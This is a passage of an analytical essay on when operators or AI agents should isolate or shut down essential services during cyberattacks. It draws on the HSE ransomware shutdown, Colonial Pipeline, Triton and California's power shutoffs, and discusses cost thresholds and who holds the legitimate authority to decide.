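Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, even if the outcome is the same. Philosophers call this the doctrine of doing and allowing. It implies that delaying a transfusion by isolating the hospital's laboratory server is worse than waiting while ransomware delays the same transfusion. In the second case criminals cause the delay, and the hospital only fails to prevent it.

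Accepting the doctrine would raise the threshold for action. For the laboratory server in the earlier example, giving double weight to the £200,000 harm of a false isolation would raise the threshold from 40% to about 57% (400,000 / (400,000 + 300,000)).

The best argument for raising the threshold for isolation is that people have a particular claim against those who harm them. A patient whose records were safe until the security team switched them off can reasonably complain to that team. A weaker argument is that isolation is certain to cause harm, while the attack it is meant to prevent is only possible. This is true, but the threshold rule already includes the probability of an attack, so raising the threshold for this reason would count that uncertainty twice.

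The hospital's role makes waiting harder to defend. A lifeguard has almost no excuse for failing to rescue a drowning swimmer, though a passer-by may have some. Hospitals are much closer to the lifeguard, because they have accepted responsibility for their patients and run the network those patients depend on.

It is also unclear whether isolation counts as causing harm or only allowing it. A hospital that switches off its own server stops providing help, and philosophers often regard withdrawing one's own help as allowing harm. If resetting a chlorine controller sends under-treated water into the mains, that is a clearer case of causing harm, though security staff may call both steps containment.

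Automation further weakens the distinction between acting and failing to act. An analyst who hesitates over a single alarm may plausibly claim to have done nothing, but someone who sets the software's threshold at 0.95 instead of 0.90 has decided in advance which of thousands of alarms it will ignore. Both the wrongful isolations and the missed attacks result from that decision.

Still, the doctrine points to a real difference between the people affected by containment. If ransomware would have encrypted a ward's records within the hour, switching them off beforehand does its patients little further harm. But a patient at a site that the attack would never have reached suffers a new harm for the benefit of others. It is reasonable to give that patient's loss extra weight, for example by looking harder for a way to spare the site or by restoring it first. This doesn't justify delaying isolation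 by default, because the hospital also has a duty to the patients whom isolation would have protected.

### Ireland switches off its health service's computers

On 14 May 2021, Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), switched off all its IT systems to contain a ransomware attack. The case shows how hard containment is to judge, but because people made the decision, it is little evidence of how well an AI would judge it.

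The fullest account is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned. The attack began on 18 March, when a member of staff opened a spreadsheet attached to a fraudulent email. On 31 March, antivirus software on that person's computer detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, but did not block them because it was in monitor mode. On 7 May, the antivirus software detected one of the tools on six servers, but HSE staff didn't notice until their security supplier emailed them on 12 and 13 May. Staff then scanned some machines and asked for servers to be restarted.

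Also on 12 May, a hospital that had found an intruder warned the HSE that the activity seemed to be coming from HSE machines. HSE staff investigated and concluded that the threat came from the hospital, when it actually came from the HSE. Isolating the supposed source would have cut off a hospital that was already dealing with the intruder.

That hospital had reset 4,500 passwords, changed its firewall settings and used its existing security tools. The same attackers had also entered the Department of Health's systems. On 13 May the department installed endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on most of its systems, and the software blocked the ransomware on the great majority of them. PwC thinks a similar response by the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption, which suggests that a gentler action would have been enough in the days before 14 May.

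The attackers launched the ransomware at about 1:00 a.m. on 14 May. Hospitals began reporting failed systems at 2:50, and HSE staff found encrypted servers in their data centre at 4:36. At 5:10, network and infrastructure specialists held a call and decided to cut all the health network's internal and external connections. The chief executive informed the board at about 6:00, and the national crisis management team first met at 8:30. By 10:00 the HSE was switching off every system.

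The specialists on the call knew that the encryption was widespread and had reached the data centre. They had no complete list of machines and applications, and no monitoring that could show which were clean. The network was also "flat", with few internal barriers, so an intruder in one organisation could move easily into others.

PwC judged that disconnecting and powering down was the most pragmatic course in these circumstances. The HSE could not realistically have isolated some parts of the network and kept others running, because the network was too open, its security controls were immature, and nobody had planned or rehearsed a partial disconnection. The decision therefore seems to pass the necessity test, but largely because of choices the HSE had made over several years. When an organisation makes drastic action necessary by failing to prepare a less drastic option, staff may be right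 to take that action, but patients may still have a legitimate complaint about the failure to prepare.

#### What the shutdown saved and what it cost

The shutdown ended the attackers' access, but nobody appears to have estimated how many systems it saved. By 5:10 the ransomware had been running for four hours. HSE managers later said that 80% of the IT environment had been encrypted. Investigators found evidence of encryption on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations, which PwC treats as a minimum. The attack could have been worse if the ransomware could spread by itself across the network's boundaries. Since people were directing it, cutting the internet connection may have achieved much of what the full shutdown did, though the specialists could hardly have known this at the time. Containment also came too late to keep the data confidential, because the attackers had already been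 copying files. The HSE later notified 90,000 people.

On the morning of the attack, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Laboratory staff went back to handwritten forms, and four maternity hospitals lost their electronic records. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient due for surgery was, not knowing that the patient had already had the operation. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and some cancer patients needed new scans before they could safely continue treatment because their treatment plans couldn't be accessed. Emergency care continued, and the ambulance service was unaffected.

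The HSE's chief executive said there was no indication that any patient had died as a result, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. That does not show that nobody was seriously harmed. PwC found too little data to establish the effect on patients, partly because staff had not yet entered paper records and partly because Covid-19 was also disrupting care. Without knowing how much damage the shutdown prevented or how much it harmed patients, no one can calculate whether it was proportionate, so the case for it rests on how bad further encryption could have been.

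There is better evidence about how the harm was distributed. According to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, the shutdown affected every HSE system, whether encrypted or not. Some independently owned, state-funded hospitals had local systems that were mostly unharmed, and their main problems came from losing the national systems that the HSE had switched off. Containment harmed their patients more than the attack itself did, although the ransomware could also have harmed those patients if it had reached the hospitals. Services that still relied on paper probably coped best, so hospitals that had replaced the most paper were more exposed.

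One hospital asked outside specialists to examine its systems. They concluded that the systems were unaffected, and the hospital was able to provide critical radiotherapy within the first week. This suggests that a central order can be necessary when issued but unnecessary for a particular site a few days later. The evidence is imperfect because PwC elsewhere lists the same hospital among those where the attackers ran the ransomware. The HSE and the hospitals had never settled which of these decisions a hospital could make for itself.

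The attackers released a decryption tool on 20 May, although the HSE had paid no ransom. Even with it, the HSE had decrypted only 47% of its servers after a month. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, it had recovered all of them and 1,075 of 1,087 applications. Staff would have had to rebuild or decrypt thousands of machines even without containment, so containment doesn't account for all 130 days. The HSE chose to restore national systems first, which delayed recovery for hospitals and community services that used their own systems. The Comptroller and Auditor General put the HSE's 2021 spending on the attack at €51 million, excluding the independent hospitals' costs and much of the staff time.

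### An agent that resets hosts and water tanks

A software agent could have acted on the detections of 31 March or 7 May, before anyone had to consider a national shutdown, but it could also have responded to a false alarm by resetting servers that wards were using. Le and Stadler (2026) trained an autonomous agent at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. Their paper, *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, shows how software can weigh these risks and how much its choices depend on the penalties its designers set.

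The agent defends a software replica of a small industrial plant. Three supervisory hosts (two operator screens and an engineering workstation) oversee two water tanks, each with its own controller. An attacker starts in the office network and tries to reach the tanks. To tamper with a tank process, the attacker must first discover a host, scan it, break in, and inspect it to learn how it controls the tanks.

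The agent can't see any of this. Its only evidence is six counts of network packets, taken every 30 seconds. One covers traffic between the different parts of the network, three cover traffic between each supervisory host and the office network, and two cover traffic between each controller and the supervisory hosts. The agent receives no water levels, so it has to infer from traffic alone whether someone has tampered with a tank.

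To learn how to interpret the counts, Le and Stadler ran attacks and ordinary activity on the replica for 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days. They modelled only how traffic depends on what the attacker is doing at that moment, because a full model of how it depends on the state of the plant would have required roughly 100 million measurements.

The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses, known as particles, about the state of the whole plant. In one guess, the attacker might control the workstation while both tanks are normal. In another, the attacker might have corrupted the first tank. Every 30 seconds, the agent uses its model to predict how each guessed state will change, and favours the guesses that fit the new packet counts. If 100 of the 500 guesses then include a corrupted first tank, the agent estimates a 20% chance that the tank is corrupted.

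The agent then chooses whether to do nothing, reset one host, reset one tank process, or reset all the hosts and processes at once. A reset reboots the component and changes its address and login details, which removes the attacker's access but can briefly interrupt operations. The agent trained in a faster simulation using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Training took about an hour on a laptop-class processor.

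#### How well it worked

Le and Stadler tested the agent on the replica against three types of attacker. The opportunistic attacker heads for a tank as quickly as possible, the explorative one studies the plant first, and the adaptive one avoids components that the agent has recently reset. Each test had 20 episodes, each representing 50 minutes divided into 100 periods.

The agent did better against all three than versions that received recent packet counts but not the 500 guesses. It performed nearly as well as an ideal agent that could see the true state of the plant. It also consistently beat a simple threshold rule in simulation. It did somewhat worse on the replica than in simulation, as its designers expected.

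Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, so it partly knows the attacker's habits. Le and Stadler did not study whether the agent would work on other plants or against other kinds of attack.

Every episode also included an attacker, whereas a real plant may go for years without one. A day has 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so an agent that needlessly reset something in one quiet period in a thousand would do so almost three times a day. The published results give the total cost of each episode, which combines the attacker's damage with the agent's disruption. A low total means little combined harm, but it doesn't show how often the agent reset a healthy tank.

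Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work "currently does not consider operational safety", which would restrict what a defender may do. In their model, a tank process is either normal or corrupted. It can't be stopped, empty or overflowing, and resets take effect at once. The agent would therefore treat a reset that left a town without water for ten minutes the same as one that took a second, unless someone had included the difference in the penalty for resetting.

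### What the costs include

The agent chooses actions to minimize its total penalty. In each period, a host adds 0.2 if the attacker has scanned it, 1.5 if the attacker has broken in, and 3.5 if the attacker has inspected it. A corrupted tank process adds 10. Resetting a host adds 2, resetting a process adds 3, and resetting everything adds 12.

The simple threshold rule multiplies the probability that a process is corrupted by 10 and resets it if the result is more than 3. If the probability is p, the condition is

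10 × p > 3, or p > 0.3.

This agrees with the general rule for acting on an alarm. The plant loses 3 from the reset whether or not the process is corrupted. A mistaken reset therefore loses 3 and a justified one saves 10 − 3 = 7, so the threshold is 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3.

The 0.3 threshold applies only to this simple rule. The learned agent has no fixed threshold because it accounts for penalties over the whole episode. A corrupted process adds another 10 to the penalty every 30 seconds until the agent resets it, so acting sooner can be worthwhile. But resetting a tank achieves little if the attacker still controls a host and can corrupt the tank again.

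Small differences between the penalties can have large effects. A host that has been broken into carries a penalty of 1.5 per period, less than the penalty of 2 for resetting it. The simple rule therefore leaves an intruder on a host even when the break-in is certain, and resets the host only if there is also more than a 25% chance that the intruder has gone on to inspect it. Some plant owners would accept this and others would be appalled, but few would notice it by glancing at a list of penalties.

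Now suppose a similar process supplies a town with water, and resetting it interrupts the supply to 2,000 homes and a dialysis clinic. The table applies the simple rule with different people included. All the numbers after the first row are invented.

| Whose losses count | Cost of a reset | Cost of a corrupted process | Reset when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and Stadler's original values | 3 | 10 | 30% |
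| Add the homes that a reset cuts off | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Add the clinic that a reset cuts off | 10 | 10 | Never |
| Also add the harm that a corrupted process does to the homes and clinic | 10 | 40 | 25% |

The rule waits for much stronger evidence when it includes the homes. Adding the clinic stops it from ever resetting the process, even when it is certain that an attacker has corrupted it, because it ignores what corrupted water could do to patients. Once the rule counts their losses on both sides, it acts at 25%, slightly sooner than it did originally. Counting outsiders' losses doesn't always make a defender more cautious, and counting them on only one side can make it dangerous.

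A single cost still doesn't show whether the loss falls on 2,000 homes or on 12 patients. The designers could give some people's losses more weight or add a constraint, such as requiring human approval before resetting the process that supplies the clinic. A high probability of an attack can outweigh a cost but not a constraint. The constraint therefore protects the clinic from false alarms but leaves it exposed if a real attack happens when nobody is available to approve the reset. Le and Stadler plan to include safety constraints when they test their approach on an industrial testbed.

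#### Who should set them

Engineers can measure how long a reset interrupts the water supply, but they can't be expected to know what ten minutes without water does to someone on dialysis. A software vendor usually knows neither. The operator can find out both, but it has a reason to underestimate losses it won't have to pay for.

The Irish recovery shows the problem with leaving the question until an emergency. The HSE had no complete list of which applications mattered most, so its IT teams began with seven clinical applications from a list it had drawn up to comply with an EU security directive. About a week later, they began prioritising by clinical risk. PwC recommended that the HSE and its hospitals work out in advance which services are critical and how quickly each must be running again after a failure. The same analysis would provide much of the information a defensive agent needs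 about the harm from cutting off each service.

It makes sense for clinicians or public health officials to estimate the harm of an interruption, for engineers to estimate its length, and for a named senior manager to approve the resulting numbers. Deciding how much delay one group should accept to protect another takes more than expertise, so representatives of the people who may lose service should have a say before the agent goes into use. A regulator could check that the operator has counted people outside its organisation.

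Publishing the exact values would help attackers, who could try to stay just below the threshold or provoke resets on purpose. An operator could keep those values confidential and still publish whose losses it counted, which services the agent may never interrupt by itself, and who approved the decision.

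## Shutdown, safe states and who may order one

Isolating a server removes only part of a service, and staff can often work around the gap, but a shutdown stops the service for everyone who depends on it. Operators who order a shutdown usually argue that the system is safer off than on, which is true only if it has a safe state.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved. This definition suits machinery that is dangerous while running, such as a press or a boiler. It suits a pumping station less well, because turning off the pumps endangers nobody in the building, but the town runs out of water. The stricter definition from the waterworks example rules out danger to anyone, including customers. Far fewer systems have a safe state in that sense, and for many of them the state is safe only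 for a while.

### When stopping is safe

A chemical plant usually has a safe state. The plant's dangers come from heat, pressure and reacting chemicals, and operators can deal with them by cutting off the feed, burning off excess gas and keeping the cooling on. Designers build some of this protection into the hardware, for example by using compressed air to hold a valve open so that a spring closes it if the air supply fails. A shutdown makes customers wait longer for their chemicals, but that is seldom an emergency.

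A plant can still be dangerous after it shuts down. When the earthquake of March 2011 struck Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the running reactors shut down automatically, as designed. But the fuel kept producing heat, the tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

A power grid has no safe state under the stricter definition, because every option open to its operator endangers someone. Switching off a line protects a repair crew, but it also stops traffic lights, heating and, once their batteries run down, ventilators in people's homes. The operator may still be right to cut off one district to save the rest.

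At the hypothetical waterworks, stopping the pumps is safe only until the reservoir empties. Fire crews then lose their hydrants, and the low pressure can let dirty groundwater into the pipes through cracks that normally leak outwards. The utility may have to tell people to boil their water for days after the pumps restart.

An intensive care unit has the least time to respond to a shutdown. If a ventilator stops, someone must replace it within minutes or squeeze a bag by hand to keep the patient breathing. If a unit has eight ventilated patients and only five free nurses, three patients have no safe state when all the ventilators stop at once. Software that monitors the hospital's network could not account for the number of free nurses unless someone had connected it to the staff rota.

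### Triton, 2017

In 2017, attackers breached the safety instrumented system at a Saudi petrochemical refinery. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that such a system halts an industrial process when it detects unsafe conditions. According to CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems*, the attackers gained remote access to an engineering workstation for the system and used malware called Triton to reprogram its controllers.

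US prosecutors later charged a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute, alleging that he and others designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared to run normally (Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). The refinery worked with sulphur, which carried a risk of explosion, according to Fortune (2022).

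Triton instead caused a fault in which a check on the controllers' code failed, some of the controllers entered what the security firm FireEye called a "failed safe state", and the process stopped. The indictment lists two such emergency shutdowns. No person approved them and no AI took part. The controllers responded to the failed check without trying to classify the threat, and finding the malware took a human investigation.

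Miller, Brubaker and colleagues describe the shutdown as inadvertent in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*. FireEye, quoted by TechTarget, reasoned that an attacker who only wanted to stop the plant could have sent a halt command or deliberately loaded faulty code. This attacker kept trying to get working code onto the controllers. FireEye's conclusion is an inference about motive, but it fits the attacker's persistence.

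The Triton attack is good evidence that it can be sensible to let a machine shut down a plant without human approval. The rule was narrow, engineers could test it beforehand, and the refinery had a safe state it could be put into. But the safety system stopped the plant because the attackers made a mistake and their code failed a check. Code that passed might have left the plant running.

FireEye's point about the halt command is more worrying for other kinds of infrastructure. An attacker can easily stop a system that shuts down whenever it detects a possible internal fault. At the refinery, that would have meant lost production. If the controllers at a waterworks followed the same rule, an attacker could cut off the town's water by loading a bad file.

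### Why "off" is seldom fully reversible

Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate at the refinery, told a security conference in 2019 that engineers had blamed the first stoppage on a mechanical fault. They restarted the plant with the intruders still inside its safety system. A safe state gives people time to find out what went wrong, but restarting may be unsafe if they get the diagnosis wrong.

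Restarting can be dangerous even without an attacker. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while starting up a unit after maintenance. The vapour ignited, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. During startup, equipment passes through levels and temperatures that are rare in normal running, and operators have to do more of the work by hand.

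Power grids are also difficult to restart, because most power stations need electricity to start. After a total blackout, operators begin with a few stations that can start on their own, often hydroelectric plants or ones with diesel generators, and use them to start the others. They then reconnect customers in small blocks so that supply keeps matching demand. Each block may draw more power than it did before the blackout, because its fridges and heaters all come on at once.

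Regulators sometimes treat restarting as a separate decision from shutting down. In September 2016, a week after workers detected a petrol leak in Alabama, the US pipeline regulator ordered Colonial Pipeline to shut part of one of its main lines. Colonial also had to get the regulator's approval for a restart plan, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PHMSA orders Colonial to shut Line No. 1 down, prepare restart plan* (2016).

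How long a restart takes should affect the decision to stop. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm for each hour the service is off, and stopping a real attack prevents a net 300 units. If a restart takes one hour, the threshold rule calls for stopping when the probability of an attack exceeds 1 / (1 + 300), or about 0.3%. If a restart takes 130 hours, the threshold is 130 / (130 + 300), or about 30%. These invented figures probably understate the difference, since an hour without fuel or water does more harm once local stocks run out.

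### Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021

Colonial had a much larger shutdown in May 2021, when staff stopped its entire pipeline system after a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted its office computers with ransomware. The pipelines carry petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor and supply nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. As in Ireland, people made the decision to shut down, so the case is little evidence of how an AI would judge.

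The fullest timeline is in the chief executive's written testimony to the US Senate (Blount, 2021, *Hearing Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security*). According to Blount, an employee found a ransom note on a system in the IT network just before 5:00 a.m. and told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a shutdown. Staff began it at about 5:55 and by 6:10 had confirmed that they had stopped all 5,500 miles of the pipeline, which has about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

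Blount had given NPR (2021) a different account a few days earlier, saying that the note appeared on a screen in the control room and that the supervisor decided immediately. The discrepancy matters because a ransom note in the control room would be much stronger evidence that the attackers were close to the pipeline's controls. The written testimony is more precise and probably more reliable, but it doesn't explain what happened during most of the hour before the shutdown began.

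The company stopped because the malware might spread to the OT network, if it had not already. Staff didn't know where the attack had started or how far it had gone. A month later, investigators from the security firm Mandiant had still not confirmed any intrusion into the OT network.

The supervisor didn't need permission. Everyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to field staff, has "stop work authority", which lets them halt operations if they think safety is at risk. This is sensible on an industrial site, where a worker who sees a hazard shouldn't have to persuade a manager before acting. To show how the company trains people to respond to any threat, Blount gave the example of an extension cord that someone might trip over. Stopping work around a loose cord harms nobody, but the same authority let one supervisor interrupt nearly half the East Coast's fuel supply, and the people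 most at risk from that were hundreds of miles away.

The equipment was in a safe state once the pipeline stopped, but keeping it there took a lot of work. Staff kept the lines under pressure so that they could restart sooner, which meant reading gauges by hand. They also drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the route and flew over it more often than usual, because at first they couldn't rule out a physical attack as well.

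Colonial got some local lines running manually within hours and began returning the whole system to service on the evening of 12 May. It had stopped the pipeline in 15 minutes but took about five and a half days to begin the full restart. According to NPR, filling stations ran out of fuel in 11 states and Washington. A senator put the number of stations without fuel at nearly 16,000, though panic buying caused part of the shortage.

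### Was stopping right?

Blount told the hearing that even a "one percent chance" of a compromised OT system justified the shutdown (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Taken as the threshold F / (F + M), that figure implies that the harm stopping prevents (M) is 99 times the harm of stopping unnecessarily (F), though he probably didn't mean it as a calculation.

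That could be true in the worst case. Attackers who controlled the pumps and valves might burst a line and cause a fire near people's homes. But a ransomware gang wants money, and Blount himself said that DarkSide did not typically go after such systems. A more likely danger was that the ransomware would spread by accident and leave control room staff unable to see what the pipeline was doing. They would then have had to shut it down anyway, under worse conditions. An orderly shutdown is better than a blind one, but it is hard to believe that the difference is worth 99 times the harm of a fuel shortage across 11 states.

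The supervisor had less information than this. At 5:00 a.m. it may not have been clear who the attackers were, and nobody had ever stopped the whole pipeline, except for a couple of hours around the start of 2000 as a precaution against the Y2K bug. The later finding that the OT network seemed clean does not show that the decision was wrong, because it could have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time and still turned out to be unnecessary.

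Senator Portman called disconnecting the operational systems "an appropriate response", and the senators mostly criticised the company's defences and its payment of a $4.4 million ransom. The reason for the shutdown was also disputed. CNN reported in May 2021, citing people briefed on the matter, that Colonial had halted operations because the attack had compromised its billing system and it worried that it couldn't charge customers correctly. Blount did not give this reason in his testimony, though he did say that the company had to restore critical IT systems before it could safely restart. Staff could have had both worries. If billing was part of the reason, the company shut down partly to protect its own revenue, which is a poor reason to leave ambulances short of fuel.

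A less drastic option was to cut the links between the office and operational networks and keep pumping. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021) identified the links themselves as a vulnerability. Blount didn't say whether anyone had considered cutting them, or whether the pipeline could have run for long without its office systems. The company discussed operating the whole system by hand, but its operations team thought repairing the computers would be quicker. Many of the people who knew how to run the pipeline manually had retired.

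The pipeline regulator later criticised Colonial's preparations for a restart, and in 2022 proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million. It alleged that the company had not tested a communication plan for manual operation at six locations between Louisiana and New Jersey, and that its "ad-hoc approach" to a manual restart had increased the risks to the pipeline. A law firm's commentary, Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, questioned whether pushing operators towards manual control would serve safety. That doubt is fair for a system built to run by computer. Still, an operator that can restart quickly can justify stopping on weaker evidence, which is a reason to prepare for a restart.

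Senator Hassan asked whether Colonial's cost-benefit analyses had included the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy. Blount replied, "I would not say that we approached it that way", and said the company had always concentrated on running the pipeline safely and securely. So the supervisor seems to have had no company estimate of F, the harm a needless shutdown would do to the public.

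### An AI in the supervisor's place

An AI agent with access to Colonial's logs might have had more information about the attack than the supervisor did. The attackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours, according to the committee's chairman, and the agent could have flagged the transfer before the ransom note appeared. The agent could also have checked within minutes whether any infected machine had exchanged traffic with the OT network.

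An agent could have searched that traffic only if Colonial had recorded it, and finding nothing would not have proved that the OT network was clean. Blount said that it takes days to see what an attacker has corrupted. The attackers probably got in through an old remote-access profile that the company's security tests had not revealed. An agent that relied on the company's list of accounts might have missed it too.

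The agent could have ordered the stop at 5:00 instead of 5:55. If the attackers had been moving into the OT network, those 55 minutes might have mattered a great deal. Based on the evidence Mandiant had found by June, stopping earlier would have made no difference, except that nobody would have had time to phone a colleague for a second opinion.

The agent's design determines what it could have weighed. A classifier would have had no information about an airport's remaining jet fuel. A language-model agent could have looked up fuel stocks and estimated when each airport or ambulance station would run short. Like the supervisor, it would have had trouble predicting that drivers would fill rubbish bags with petrol or that the government would relax the limits on truck drivers' hours.

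Better data would not settle how much extra risk to ambulance patients across the East Coast is acceptable to make a fire beside the pipeline less likely. An agent can describe that trade-off, but if it acts, it also decides how much weight to give each risk, based on priorities that came from its developers, its training or the company that installed it. The supervisor had no agreed answer either. But the Senate could summon the supervisor's chief executive a month later and make him defend the decision under oath, and it isn't obvious whom it would have summoned to defend how a model weighed the risks.

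### The argument from legitimacy

Some critics would object to an AI making this decision even if it decided well. Their argument has five steps.

1. Stopping an essential service protects some people by putting others at risk.
2. Those others have not agreed to this, and most can't switch to another supplier.
3. Choosing who bears a serious risk on these terms requires public authority, meaning a power that the law gives to someone who must answer to the public for its use.
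4. A security vendor's model has no public authority.
5. So it should not stop an essential service on its own judgement.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. People can agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about whether a remote village should lose its water to protect a city. Greater accuracy doesn't settle that disagreement, so the power to decide shouldn't go to a machine just because it decides best, as one may soon do. People need a procedure that the losing side can accept, in roughly the way that a patient's consent matters even when the surgeon is right about the operation.

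In *Ethics of AI and Cybersecurity When Sovereignty Is at Stake* (2019), Paul Timmers, a former European Commission director responsible for cybersecurity, extends the argument from companies to states. He connects the use of AI in cybersecurity with sovereignty, which depends partly on citizens accepting their government's authority, and with strategic autonomy, by which he means the ability to decide and act on essential aspects of a society's long-term future. When a foreign supplier sets the threshold at which a country's waterworks shut down and can change it in an overnight update, the government loses some control over a service its citizens expect it to guarantee, even if the supplier never misuses its position.

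This is a good reason to worry about who controls the software, but it applies to more than AI. A foreign contractor with a remote off switch would raise the same problem without any machine learning. A government that built and ran its own model would protect its sovereignty, but it could still cut off a dialysis clinic without having asked anyone whether clinics should be exempt. Sovereignty determines which country decides, but the patients also need that country to decide fairly.

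Timmers describes three broad approaches to strategic autonomy: managing the risks, forming partnerships with trusted countries, and treating some technologies as a global common good. Managing the risks is the most practical for a single utility. The utility could buy a foreign model, let it isolate office machines, let only local staff order a shutdown, and test each update before giving the model any new powers.

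#### Authority given in advance

Private operators already make these choices. Colonial's supervisor held no public office, and Blount described the decision to pay the ransom as "solely ours as a private company". Waiting for a minister's approval would also be a choice about who bears the risk, since the attack would continue in the meantime. If stopping a service needs public authority, leaving a compromised one running seems to need it too.

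Defenders of automation can add that public authorities don't have to decide case by case. Electricity grids have relays that disconnect districts when demand exceeds supply and the frequency of the current falls too low. They act too quickly for anyone to approve each disconnection. In August 2019, such relays cut off about a million customers in Britain, including Newcastle Airport. The relays had no authority of their own but carried out schemes that engineers and regulators had agreed beforehand. The network companies had already chosen who would lose power when they set the order in which districts would be disconnected.

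This shows that the argument moves too quickly from its fourth step to its fifth. Software doesn't need its own authority to apply a rule made by people who have it, but those people have to know roughly what they are approving. A relay responds to one measurement at a published value, so a regulator can work out in advance when it will act and whom it will affect. Permission to "close the works if an attack is likely enough" delegates far more when a trained model judges the likelihood and its maker retrains it every few months, because a regulator could approve that wording with little idea of when the town would lose its water.

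### California's power shutoffs

California offers a practical test of whether rules can make it legitimate for a private company to cut off the public's electricity. Power lines there can start wildfires in dry, windy weather. The Camp Fire of November 2018, which began at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) transmission line, killed 85 people. To prevent such fires, utilities may switch off lines before such weather arrives, which is called a public safety power shutoff. A manager at the utility makes the decision, guided by weather forecasts and fire models.

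The California Public Utilities Commission set most of the rules between 2018 and 2021. A utility may use a shutoff only as a last resort and must explain why other measures would not have been enough. Where possible, it must warn emergency services and other critical facilities two to three days ahead and ordinary customers one to two days ahead, and then warn people again in the last few hours. It must make sure that customers who depend on electrical medical equipment have received the warning, if necessary by sending someone to the door. It must report on each shutoff within ten working days, and the commission can fine it.

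PG&E's shutoffs of October 2019 severely tested these arrangements. The largest cut off more than 900,000 customer accounts. PG&E's website failed when people needed it, and across three shutoffs the company gave no warning to about 50,000 customers and about 1,100 medically dependent ones. In 2021 the commission fined it $106 million, including $86 million in bill credits that customers had already received.

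The commission also found that the state's three largest utilities had failed to properly weigh the harm of losing power against the risk of fire. It ordered them to give up the revenue from electricity they didn't sell during shutoffs until they could show they had improved. This failure was more fundamental than a broken website, because the companies had been allowed to decide who would bear a risk.

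California's electric utilities also had a financial reason to cut off power too readily. The state's courts can hold a utility liable for property that its lines burn even if it was not negligent, while customers bear most of the losses from a blackout. A pipeline or water company may face a similar imbalance in a cyberattack, because an explosion would destroy its reputation and a precautionary closure might earn it sympathy. Making the utilities give up revenue was a way to shift some of the losses from a shutoff back to the people ordering it.

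On balance, the California case supports the reply to the legitimacy argument, although the rules did little good until someone enforced them. The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker on timing, because forecasters can see a windstorm coming days ahead, while ransomware may give no warning.

A later PG&E programme is closer in this respect. Since 2021 the company has set many lines to switch off automatically within a tenth of a second when, for example, a branch touches them. Nobody approves the cut and customers get no notice. In roughly the first three months the settings caused more than 500 outages affecting over 560,000 customers, and the commission's president demanded better communication and more help for vulnerable people. The programme continued, and PG&E says it has greatly reduced the number of fires. So a public authority can accept unannounced automatic shutdowns, but these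 were for one kind of physical fault on individual lines. That is very different from allowing software to close a region's fuel supply because it suspects an intruder.

### What an automatic cyber shutdown could satisfy

The table applies California's conditions to software with the power to stop an essential service during a cyberattack.

| Condition | Could an automatic cyber shutdown meet it? |
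|---|---|
| Last resort | Partly. The software can check that gentler steps have failed, provided that the operator has built and rehearsed them |
| Advance notice | Seldom by days. Sometimes by hours, if a reservoir or fuel stock keeps customers supplied after the stop |
| Protection of medically dependent people | Yes, if the operator keeps an up-to-date register and has arranged backup supplies. Someone still has to knock on doors |
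| Later review | Yes, if the software records its evidence, the options it rejected and the threshold it used |
| Penalties | Only against the company or people responsible for it |

The requirement that shutdown be a last resort is the hardest condition to verify. Ireland's health service could not disconnect part of its network because nobody had planned how, and Colonial Pipeline may have been in a similar position. Software at either organisation could have correctly reported that it had no less drastic option. A regulator would need to examine the operator's alternatives before authorising automatic shutdown, and refuse if there were none.

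Warning every customer before a shutdown could also tell the attackers that the operator had found them, and frequent false warnings would teach people to ignore the real one. A short private warning to hospitals, fire services and dialysis clinics avoids most of these problems. The operator can also announce the policy long before any attack, so that a clinic knows its water might be shut off automatically and can install a tank.

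How long a safe state can last suggests a limit on what the software may decide. At the hypothetical waterworks, it could stop treatment and hold back suspect water without asking anyone, because the reservoir can supply the town for ten hours. It would alert the hospital and the health authority at once, and its authority to keep the works closed would expire well before the reservoir ran out. By the fourth hour, say, a named manager would have to confirm the closure or reopen the works.

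The rule would also have to cover what happens if the manager doesn't answer. If the waterworks stay closed, the town eventually loses its water, and if they reopen automatically, it may get water that an attacker has poisoned. The utility can estimate how likely each outcome is, but a public body should decide in advance which risk to take, after hearing from the hospital and others who would be affected.

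## Cascading failure and harm to outsiders

Closing a waterworks for a few hours is tolerable only if the services around it still work. The hospital needs power, the tanker company needs its phones, and the next town needs water to spare. A cascading failure, in which one failure causes others, can take away all of these at once. It can also start with a decision at an organisation the victims have never dealt with.

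### How failures spread

Three mechanisms can turn one fault into a widespread outage, and a precaution against one of them may be useless against the others.

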